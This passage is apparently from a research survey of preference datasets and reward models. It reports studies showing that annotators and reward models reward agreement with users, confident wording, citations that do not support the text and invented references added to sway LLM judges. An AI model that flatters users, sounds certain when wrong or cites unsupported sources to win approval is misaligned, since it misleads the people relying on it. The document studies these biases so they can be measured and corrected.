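3. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the annotator's choice from all the features together.

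The regression has the form

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

where each α is the effect of one feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the gap in scores broken down into a sum of features.

The full list falls roughly into four groups:

- **Content:** truthful, relevant, informative, rigorous, logically sound, better supported.
- **Writing:** grammatically sound, well written, structured, concise, higher reading age.
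- **Manner:** authoritative, polite, friendly, empathetic, optimistic, motivating, funny, entertaining, engaging, persuasive.
- **Fit to the user:** agrees with beliefs the user stated, agrees with beliefs the user implied, matches the user's writing style.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

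Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression six times, each time leaving out a sixth of the data, and then refitted it with individual features left out. In some of these checks, authoritativeness was the strongest predictor. Their appendix shows 95% credible intervals for every feature in graphs rather than numbers, so it would be unwise to rank features with similar effects exactly.

The instructions given to GPT-4 defined "authoritative" as writing in "confident, commanding, or forceful ways" that may lack nuance, which describes assertiveness rather than an appeal to authority. The "better supported" feature, which includes references and citations, is closer to authority but doesn't separate a useful source from a famous name. Several features relate to liking, though none is specifically about praise. The list has no features for social proof, scarcity, reciprocity, commitment or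 unity.

Adding scarcity to the list would probably not have helped. The regression is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior assumption, here that every effect is probably tiny (a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 0.01). Thousands of informative pairs easily outweigh that assumption, but a handful can't. Suppose the two responses differed on a tactic in only 15 of the 15,000 pairs, and annotators chose the response that used it every time. The estimated chance of winning for that tactic alone would be about 50.02%, which would look like indifference on the graph.

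### Finding features without a list

A list can only confirm or reject what its authors thought of. Movva and colleagues instead looked for whatever consistently separates the two answers in a pair. They studied seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding:

1. They converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's.
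2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features, here 32 per dataset, of which only about four are active for any one pair.
3. They showed a language model five pairs in which a feature was strong and asked it to describe what separated the answers. A second model tested each description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the descriptions that fitted. Of 224 features, 160 survived.
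4. They used a regression to estimate how well each surviving feature predicts annotators' choices.

The first three steps find measurable preferences and don't use the annotators' choices at all. The regression in the last step finds expressed preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is positive if answer A has more of the feature and negative if B does, and β is the feature's effect. Including the difference in word count, ℓ, keeps a feature from getting credit for making answers longer. Sharma and colleagues included concision among their features but not word count.

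Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is answer A's chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, a change of +10 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 55% of the time, not 60%. The largest effect on Sharma and colleagues' list, 56%, would be about +12 points on this scale.

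The table gives some of the largest effects. LMArena is a website where people choose between two models' answers, and the Reddit data compare comments by how many votes they received. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and Tulu 3 is a mixture of data for training an open model.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
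| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
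| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |

Most of these are preferences about relevance, format and safety. In all, 98 of the 160 features predicted choices beyond what chance would explain.

Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. To compare them, Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same 12 features. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, while PRISM annotators disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Reddit users preferred a critical stance that stressed harms, and Community Alignment annotators preferred answers without one. Refusals split the datasets too. Annotators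 in HH-RLHF favoured answers that deflected unethical requests, whereas LMArena voters often chose the answer that complied. (The researchers later reversed some of those votes to make a reward model safer.)

If annotators like expert-sounding answers in HH-RLHF, a developer therefore can't assume the same of LMArena without checking. Developers often train on a mix of datasets, and opposite preferences might partly cancel out or combine in unexpected ways.

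### Looking for the missing principles

None of the 160 descriptions clearly matches scarcity, urgency, reciprocity, social proof or unity. The table lists the closest descriptions beside the features that Sharma and colleagues chose. Its numbers are changes in win rate.

| Principle | Features in Sharma and colleagues | Closest features in Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authoritative (confident wording), better supported | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority: +17 in Community Alignment |
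| Liking | Agreement, friendliness, politeness, empathy, matching style | Affirmation or good wishes: 0 in HH-RLHF; generic emotional support: +7 in PRISM |
| Social proof | None | No emphasis on community or social ties: +20 in Community Alignment |
| Scarcity and urgency | None | Luxury and exclusivity: −10 in Community Alignment; focus on time management: +8 in the same data |
| Reciprocity | None | Explicit offer of help: +1 in HH-RLHF |
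| Commitment | None | None |
| Unity | None | Growth, resilience and community support: −7 in Community Alignment |

Even the closest matches are poor. An answer can recommend an exclusive hotel without claiming that only two rooms are left, or give advice about managing time without pressing the reader to act by Friday. "Respect authority" describes answers that recommend, for example, deferring to parents or officials, which an answer can do without citing anyone. An offer of help becomes reciprocity only when it comes with a request. Answers that recommended places off the beaten path did slightly worse in Community Alignment (−7). The annotators may have preferred popular choices, but they could equally have wanted somewhere easy to reach.

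The empty cells don't show that annotators are indifferent, because the method can miss rare or small differences. An autoencoder with only 32 features can rebuild more pairs if it uses them for common differences. The rarest of the 160 features separates about 1% of pairs, and most separate 5% or more. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, they found 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 at the usual setting. An embedding also summarises a whole answer, so a single phrase such as "this price ends on Friday" might hardly change it. The comparison between datasets left out any feature that separated fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

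On average, the features achieve 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure is 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the features don't describe most of what a reward model can predict in HH-RLHF. Some of the remainder may be correctness or relevance to the prompt, which the researchers expect their method to miss, and some could be compliance tactics.

A tester interested in the rarer principles therefore has to search for them directly, by applying a codebook to both answers in every pair and reporting how many pairs have the tactic in only one answer. If there are only 12 such pairs, the tester should report that count without a win rate.

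### Manipulation and eloquence in HH-RLHF

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting tactics in a whole dataset. The study used GPT-4 Turbo to label both answers in all 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF for 19 features, including whether the answer was "manipulative". That label applied to 0.7% of chosen answers and 1.3% of rejected ones. The full tables are in an earlier version of the paper, *SEAL* (2024).

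Those two figures limit how much the dataset can reveal. Even if no pair had two manipulative answers, only 2% of pairs, or about 3,200, would have a manipulative answer on one side. Manipulative answers would have won about 35% of these comparisons, and any overlap would lower that figure. Annotators evidently tend to reject answers that GPT-4 Turbo labels as manipulative. This counts against a broad claim that people reward manipulation of any kind, but those answers may also have been harmful or unhelpful in other ways. The labelling instructions also didn't define "manipulative", so a polite appeal to experts could easily have gone unlabelled.

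Revel and colleagues then looked at what a reward model learned from these data. They compared two small models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on other datasets and one trained on those datasets plus HH-RLHF. For each, they regressed the score of an answer on its features:

score = prompt effect + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + error

Each t is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, except for sentiment, which can also be negative. Each β is the number of points associated with the feature when the other features stay the same.

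| Feature | Points without HH-RLHF | Points with HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Manipulative | −0.17 | −0.18 |

Harmlessness was a goal of the HH-RLHF dataset and distinguished the responses in many pairs, and the reward for it changed by almost three points after training. The penalty for manipulation hardly changed, as one would expect if very few pairs provided information about it, although part of the annotators' dislike of manipulation could also have been captured by the harmlessness score. The reward for eloquence existed before training on HH-RLHF and became smaller afterwards, so a tester who looked only at the finished model might wrongly attribute that reward to HH-RLHF.

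GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same helpfulness and harmlessness labels in 73% of pairs. The researchers also checked pairs by hand and found many hard to tell apart. The labels are yes-or-no, so two answers labeled helpful can still differ a good deal in how helpful they are. But when two answers are about equally good, annotators may choose almost at random or by tone and style. The trained reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs.

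The researchers also had a small language model reword 1% of the data while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant link to new disagreements. For example, when rewording made the chosen answer less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13%. This suggests that the reward model responds to positive tone itself, not only to the better content that may come with it.

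### Correlation, overlap and machine-made labels

All three studies find features that correlate with annotators' choices or a model's scores, but most of their results can't show what caused those choices or scores. For example, annotators in Community Alignment appeared to dislike sustainability (a change of −34 points), but they were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

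A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability, including in answers to people who ask about it. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if that feature doesn't cause people's choices. A model could likewise learn to reward appeals to experts if the answers that contain them are also better researched.

Overlap between features makes the coefficients harder to interpret. In HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo labelled 96.3% of chosen answers honest, compared with 93.5% of rejected ones. Yet in the regression by Revel and colleagues, honesty lowers the trained reward model's score by 0.17 points. Coherence was also more common in chosen answers, but its coefficient is −0.38. These results don't establish that the model penalizes honesty and coherence. Honest answers are usually helpful and harmless too, so honesty's coefficient can easily be negative once the regression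 accounts for those features. The researchers removed any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variation, but that rule still leaves a lot of overlap.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated all their features together. Agreement with stated beliefs and agreement with implied beliefs were hard to tell apart, so they reported a combined effect, reducing the 24 features to 23. Their regression also holds "persuasive" constant, but an appeal to experts may win because it makes an answer more persuasive. In that case, part of authority's effect is counted as persuasiveness. Movva and colleagues avoid this by testing one feature at a time with only length held constant, but each estimate then includes the effects of everything that tends to occur with that feature. Running both kinds of regression would show how much the answer depends on this choice.

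Language models supplied the labels in all three studies. Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with labels from Claude 2. *SEAL* compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels with those from two small open models on 1% of the data. The labels largely agreed on harmlessness and coherence, but in some comparisons they were uncorrelated on eloquence and sentiment. The small models may have been worse at the task, but the coefficients for eloquence and sentiment are still less secure than their small statistical errors suggest. A labelling model may also have some of the same preferences as the reward model under test, which would make the reward model's preferences look more reasonable than they are.

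Annotators' explanations offer a partial check. For 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues compared the written reason for each choice with the features active in that pair. At least one active feature matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This check works better for lists and bullet points than for compliance tactics, because people can misjudge why they chose something and few would write that a famous name swayed them.

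Average effects can also hide disagreement between annotators. Prose instead of lists was the least popular feature in Community Alignment, yet an estimated 18% of annotators prefer it. The preference for traditional choices that respect authority varied significantly with the annotator's country. A tactic with an average effect of zero could therefore still appeal to one group of annotators while putting off another.

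## Authority in preference data: confident tone, expertise and citations

An assistant that recommends backing up files can sound authoritative in at least three ways. It can be blunt: "You need a second copy." It can talk like a specialist: "Given annualised failure rates for mechanical drives, redundancy is essential." It can also cite a source: "According to a large storage firm, about one drive in seventy fails each year." Researchers have called all three "authority", although only the third appeals to an outside source. Annotators could easily reward one and dislike another, so we need separate evidence for each.

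### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. Their models are long out of date, but they measured the tone, the rated quality and the actual errors of the same answers. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. To vary the style, the researchers gave the models one of four instructions that annotators couldn't see:

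- be cautious, defensive and unsure, like someone new to the topic
- be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, like someone who knows it well
- use short, simple words, as if speaking to a child
- use long words and technical terms, like an expert

With a baseline that had no style instruction, this produced 1,500 answers. One group of annotators scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked seven kinds of error, including factual mistakes and repetition, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Because the instructions might change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

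| Style | Marked by annotators | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Annotators marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, 2.2% against the researchers' 24.6%. In the cautious answers, they marked more than half as many as the researchers did. The researchers' figures are rough, because each of the five styles had only about 60 answers and the researchers knew what they were testing. Still, the gap for assertive answers is far too wide to be chance.

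Annotators had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair and typically over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. An annotator working that fast will probably look up only claims that sound doubtful.

Annotators may lower a rating only slightly for a factual error, even when they notice it. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues found that a factual error reduced the overall score much less than a refusal did.

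Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, so each statistically accounts for nearly half the variation in the other (0.68² = 0.46). Assertiveness may have raised the quality ratings, but better answers may also have seemed more assertive. The third group's instructions asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and better answers are usually more persuasive. Annotators' overall impression of an answer can also affect how they rate its particular features. When the researchers paired a question with an answer to a different one, annotators marked more factual errors in that answer, although its facts were no less true.

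The style instructions come closer to a proper experiment. Assertive answers scored slightly higher on quality than the baseline, and cautious answers scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make answers shorter, so annotators may have marked these answers down more for being less helpful than for their tone. Training with RLHF may also make models sound more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary because the models' training also differed in other ways.

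### The penalty for hedging

If annotators reward confidence for its own sake, phrases like "I'm certain" should be more common in the answers they choose than in the ones they reject. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Relying on the Unreliable* by searching four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, for strengtheners, which express certainty, and weakeners, which express doubt.

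| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Strengtheners and weakeners were both slightly more common in rejected answers. In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with a strengthener, and they liked answers with a weakener least. They seem to penalise doubt without rewarding stated certainty. Movva and colleagues similarly found that uncertain or deflecting answers tended to lose in HH-RLHF. The preference is mild, though, and one of the four datasets is synthetic, so some of the choices may not be human.

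A plain statement already sounds confident, which may explain why strengtheners don't help. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened with a strengthener, about as often when it opened plainly, as in "The answer is", and only about 10% of the time when it opened with a weakener.

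The mild preference in the data can become a strong one in a reward model. Zhou and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant model trained on the same four datasets, again using questions about capitals. Plain wording scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain wording and weakeners gives the plain version a 99.7% chance of being preferred. The weakener made up much of each short reply, so the penalty would probably be smaller in an answer of several paragraphs.

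In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared copies of the same answer that differed only in stated confidence. They took answers from RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and ended one copy of each with a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even for answers that RewardBench lists as the worse of a pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better answer a low one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

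Ordinary hedges, which are more common than explicit scores such as "Confidence: 9", have a similar effect on newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the field at the time. It added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it by 22.6% on average. The 2024 result has therefore held up, at least for reward models and questions with a correct answer.

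Contentious topics are an exception to the preference for directness. According to Movva and colleagues, annotators tended to reject answers that gave definitive opinions on such topics. If a user asks whether a country should abolish inheritance tax, an answer that explains why people disagree may be accurate, and half the annotators may think a firm yes is wrong. Testers should analyse these questions separately, because an average over all topics could hide both preferences.

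### Jargon and credentials

The evidence on displays of expertise is thinner. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between complexity and rated quality, but annotators also tended to rate complex answers as more assertive, so tone may explain part of the correlation. Jargon didn't hide factual errors the way assertiveness did. Annotators marked about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex answers, a difference of about four answers that could be due to chance.

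Complex language seemed to hide repetition from annotators. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers, but annotators marked it in only 3.2%. A reader working through long words may not notice when a sentence repeats the previous point. A reward model could therefore penalize padding less when it sounds technical.

An answer can also gain authority from a claim about who wrote it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) put labels such as "Human", "Expert" and "Unknown" on pairs of answers, swapped the labels and counted how often an LLM judge changed its verdict. On questions that ask for a simple explanation, an "Expert" label swayed OpenAI's GPT-4o more than a "Human" label did. Because the answers stayed the same, any change in verdict must have come from the labels or from randomness in the judge.

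This result may not carry over to ordinary preference data. An assistant would have to claim the credential in its reply, as in "Speaking as a data-recovery specialist", and annotators who know they are reading a chatbot may find that false or absurd. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, an answer that presented the assistant as a person counted as an error. "Experts agree" would sound less odd and is closer to what Cialdini means by authority, but neither study tests that phrase on its own.

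### Citations that people can check

Citations are different because a reader can check them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who put their own questions to pairs of AI models with web search. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar platform for scientific questions, whose first annotators were 102 researchers. Both studies added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, so a positive coefficient for a feature means that answers with more of it tended to win.

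| Feature | *Search Arena* (general public) | *SciArena* (mostly researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the text | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare claims with the cited web pages in about 800 conversations to separate supporting citations from irrelevant ones. In the public's votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. This suggests that many users notice citations without opening them, but doesn't prove it, because an answer with several irrelevant citations may also be better researched in other respects.

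Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better than others, while answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, so users weren't simply deferring to well-known sources either. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia's articles were often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent events. If so, users were judging whether a source suited the question, and were more discerning than the figure for irrelevant citations would suggest.

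The researchers who voted in *SciArena* rewarded supporting citations and penalised non-supporting ones. Each of the original 102 had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training beforehand. They also judged answers about scientific literature, where a wrong citation matters more than in a restaurant recommendation. Any of these differences could explain why they judged citations more strictly.

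Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the *SciArena* comparisons and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They define diversity as

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same paper give 0. Their regression also allows for the length of each answer, how much of its content the other answer lacks and which models wrote the pair.

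With these controls, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised the chance that researchers would prefer an answer by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The citation result revises the small positive coefficient in the original analysis.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second dataset, ResearchQA, where annotators who had or were working towards doctorates compared answers to research questions. Diversity added 11.7 points, while the number of citations subtracted 6.5 and mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list subtracted 10.1. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 169 comparisons. Annotators in both datasets had access to the cited sources, so we can infer little from these results about someone who sees only a name and a year.

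### Invented references and LLM judges

An LLM judge that can't open a source has to go by how the citation looks. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues found that fabricated citations made LLM judges less accurate. Ye, Wang and colleagues built on that experiment in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). They had a language model invent a plausible book, quotation or web address and add it to one answer in a pair, then counted how often six judges kept their original verdict. They also had the judges compare unaltered pairs twice, because a verdict can change even when the answers don't.

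| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after a fake citation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

The last column is the fairest measure of the citation's effect. GPT-4 Turbo kept its verdict less often than Claude 3.5 after a fake citation was added, but it changed its verdict almost as often without one. The fake-citation test used only 150 pairs, so the smallest differences could be noise. The figures also include any changes against the answer with the citation. But in the cases that Ye and colleagues examined, the judges' stated reasons for preferring an answer included the fake citation. Invented books and quotations had more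 effect than invented web addresses.

All six judges are now several generations old. For a more recent test, Hou and colleagues damaged the reference lists in ResearchQA and left the rest of each answer alone. Four open-weight judges from 2024 and 2025 then preferred the damaged answers less often:

- Scrambling the words in the titles, or changing the years, lowered the preference by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, depending on the judge and the damage.
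- Swapping web addresses between references, so that links no longer matched their titles, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points.

A swapped link would seriously mislead a reader who clicked on it, but it looks fine on the page. The results for years are odder, because wrong past years chosen at random counted against an answer more than future years, which are obviously impossible. A preference for recent-looking references could explain this, and *The Silent Judge* found that GPT-4o favoured text labelled 2025 over text labelled 1950. But in the *SciArena* data, none of Hou and colleagues' four judges showed a significant preference for newer citations.

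In ResearchQA, the human annotators clearly penalized mismatched citations, but none of the judges did. A developer who replaced expert annotators with such a judge would still reward varied citations but would lose much of the check on whether those citations are sound.

### Separating a signal from a tactic

An annotator who can't check the facts has good reason to prefer confident answers, because they are more often correct. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. Guessing would have achieved 25%. In a game where an AI's tone reliably matched its accuracy, participants correctly decided whether to trust it 97% of the time.

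Confidence is a weak signal outside such a game, however. Nearly half of the confident answers in that test were wrong. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) compared how assertive a model's explanations of the truth of political claims sounded with a separate estimate of the model's internal certainty. People's ratings of assertiveness correlated only weakly with that certainty. Training could make the signal less reliable still. Even if relying on confidence was sensible when annotators made their choices, a model rewarded for confident wording may learn to use it for wrong answers too.

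To tell whether annotators respond to quality or only to tone, a tester could write four versions of each answer: correct or wrong, and direct or hedged. A simple model of the scores is

score = αC + βD + γCD

where C is 1 for a correct answer and D is 1 for a direct one. Directness then adds β points to a wrong answer and β + γ to a correct one. Ideally β is negative and β + γ positive, so that directness helps only when the answer is right. This matches the order that Fein and colleagues consider correct for a reward model: direct and correct first, then hedged and correct, then hedged and wrong, with direct and wrong last. Their five reward models all had a positive β.

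Annotators who can't check an answer might also produce a positive β, because confident answers are more often right. The tester could show half of these annotators the verified facts first. If that half no longer prefers direct wrong answers, the others were using tone as evidence. If it still prefers them, annotators like the tone itself.

The same approach works for citations. Each answer could come with a supporting source, a real but irrelevant one, an invented one or none, and half the annotators would have to open the source before choosing. A reward model trained on the other half's choices would learn to reward citations that don't support the answer, whatever the annotators' reasons for preferring them, but the remedy depends on those reasons. More time and access to sources should help annotators who use citations as a rough guide to quality, but would do little for those who just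 like how citations look.

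## Liking in preference data: agreement, praise and warmth

People tend to like those who agree with them, compliment them or speak to them kindly, and according to Cialdini's principle of liking, they are more likely to say yes to people they like. AI assistants often do all three. Researchers mostly study these habits as sycophancy, which is why there is much more evidence on liking than on reciprocity or scarcity. Agreement, praise and warmth need separate treatment, though, because an annotator could enjoy agreement but find compliments irritating.

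Suppose the owner of the family photographs writes, "They're all on one external drive, so they're safe." An assistant could agree ("Yes, a good drive is all you need"), praise the user ("You've been far more careful than most people"), or disagree warmly ("Losing those pictures would be awful, so please make a second copy"). The warm reply gives the best advice of the three, but it would lose points under a measure of sycophancy that penalizes kindness.

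Agreement is hard to interpret because users are often right. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of choices in HH-RLHF, but their feature did not distinguish true beliefs from false ones.

### Grading agreement against the facts

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), counts agreement as sycophantic only when the answer should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. The researchers had a language model grade each answer in two steps.

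The grader first picks out the claims in the user's message and labels each one as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable, and an assistant can reasonably take the user's word for it. The grader treats an unverifiable claim differently if it suggests distorted thinking, such as a belief that large groups are plotting against the user. It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a mistaken reply could do.

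The grader then places the answer's treatment of each claim on a scale from 0 to 6:

strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation, explicit validation

"Omission" means leaving out a concern that the answer ought to raise. An answer's agreeability score is its position on this scale, and a separate yes-or-no flag marks inappropriate agreement. "Yes, a good drive is all you need" would score 6 and get the flag. An equally firm yes to a user who already keeps three copies would also score 6, but would not be flagged.

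Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the researchers didn't. The grader is evidently a little strict, so the overall sycophancy rates it gives are probably too high, but that matters less when comparing two answers to the same message.

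### The size of the preference for agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and graded those in which the user had made at least one claim, 41,783 instances in all. Chatbot Arena is the older name for LMArena. Annotators for Community Alignment chose among four answers, so the researchers compared the chosen answer with each of the other three.

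| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Tie | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The gap is the first percentage column minus the third, in percentage points. Ties were the most common outcome everywhere. In Community Alignment, the chosen answer was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference as weak.

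The preference for agreement looks somewhat stronger in the last column, which is calculated from the others. Ties carry no information about agreement, so only choices between answers that differed in agreement matter for training. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, annotators chose the more agreeable answer in 59% of these cases, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36 under the Bradley–Terry formula. That is larger than the effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression, but their estimates controlled for other features and these figures don't. The more agreeable answer may also have been longer, more helpful or correct.

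When the researchers repeated the grading with two other language models, the gap stayed positive in all three datasets. It ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. But any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the answers tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. This noise may have made the measured gap smaller than the true preference.

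### When the user is wrong

If annotators simply like flattery, they should prefer agreement whether or not the user is right. The next table gives the gap for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
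| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is large when the user is right and small when the user makes an invalid moral claim, which is roughly how sensible annotators would choose. In Community Alignment, the preference is small for valid claims and slightly negative for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was wrong.

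Some of these slices may be small, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, half of them ties, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points. Arena's +23.4 is larger than that, but Community Alignment's −2.3 could be due to chance, so it is safer to say that Community Alignment shows no clear preference for or against agreeing with bad moral claims than that its annotators penalise it.

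Arena voters may behave so differently because they vote on their own conversations, where being told they are wrong is personal criticism. HH-RLHF annotators only chose as if they had written the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters pick whatever they personally like, whereas Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries for a project about values, may have judged more carefully. Refusals could also contribute, because a less agreeable answer to a bad moral claim is sometimes a refusal or a lecture, and Arena voters strongly dislike refusals. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

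The gap also varied with the user's attitude. When users made valid claims and sounded closed to disagreement, it reached +21.8 points in Arena and +19.3 in HH-RLHF. When Arena users made invalid claims but invited criticism, it was −3.5. People who ask for an honest opinion may sometimes want one. High stakes had no consistent effect. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

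The yes-or-no flags suggest another motive. The grader also marked inappropriate pushback, where an answer challenges a user who doesn't deserve it. The figures below are calculated from the shares that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, and cover only pairs where just one answer had the fault.

| Fault in one of the two answers | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
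| Inappropriate agreement: how often that answer won | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Inappropriate pushback: how often that answer won | 41% | 26% | 39% |

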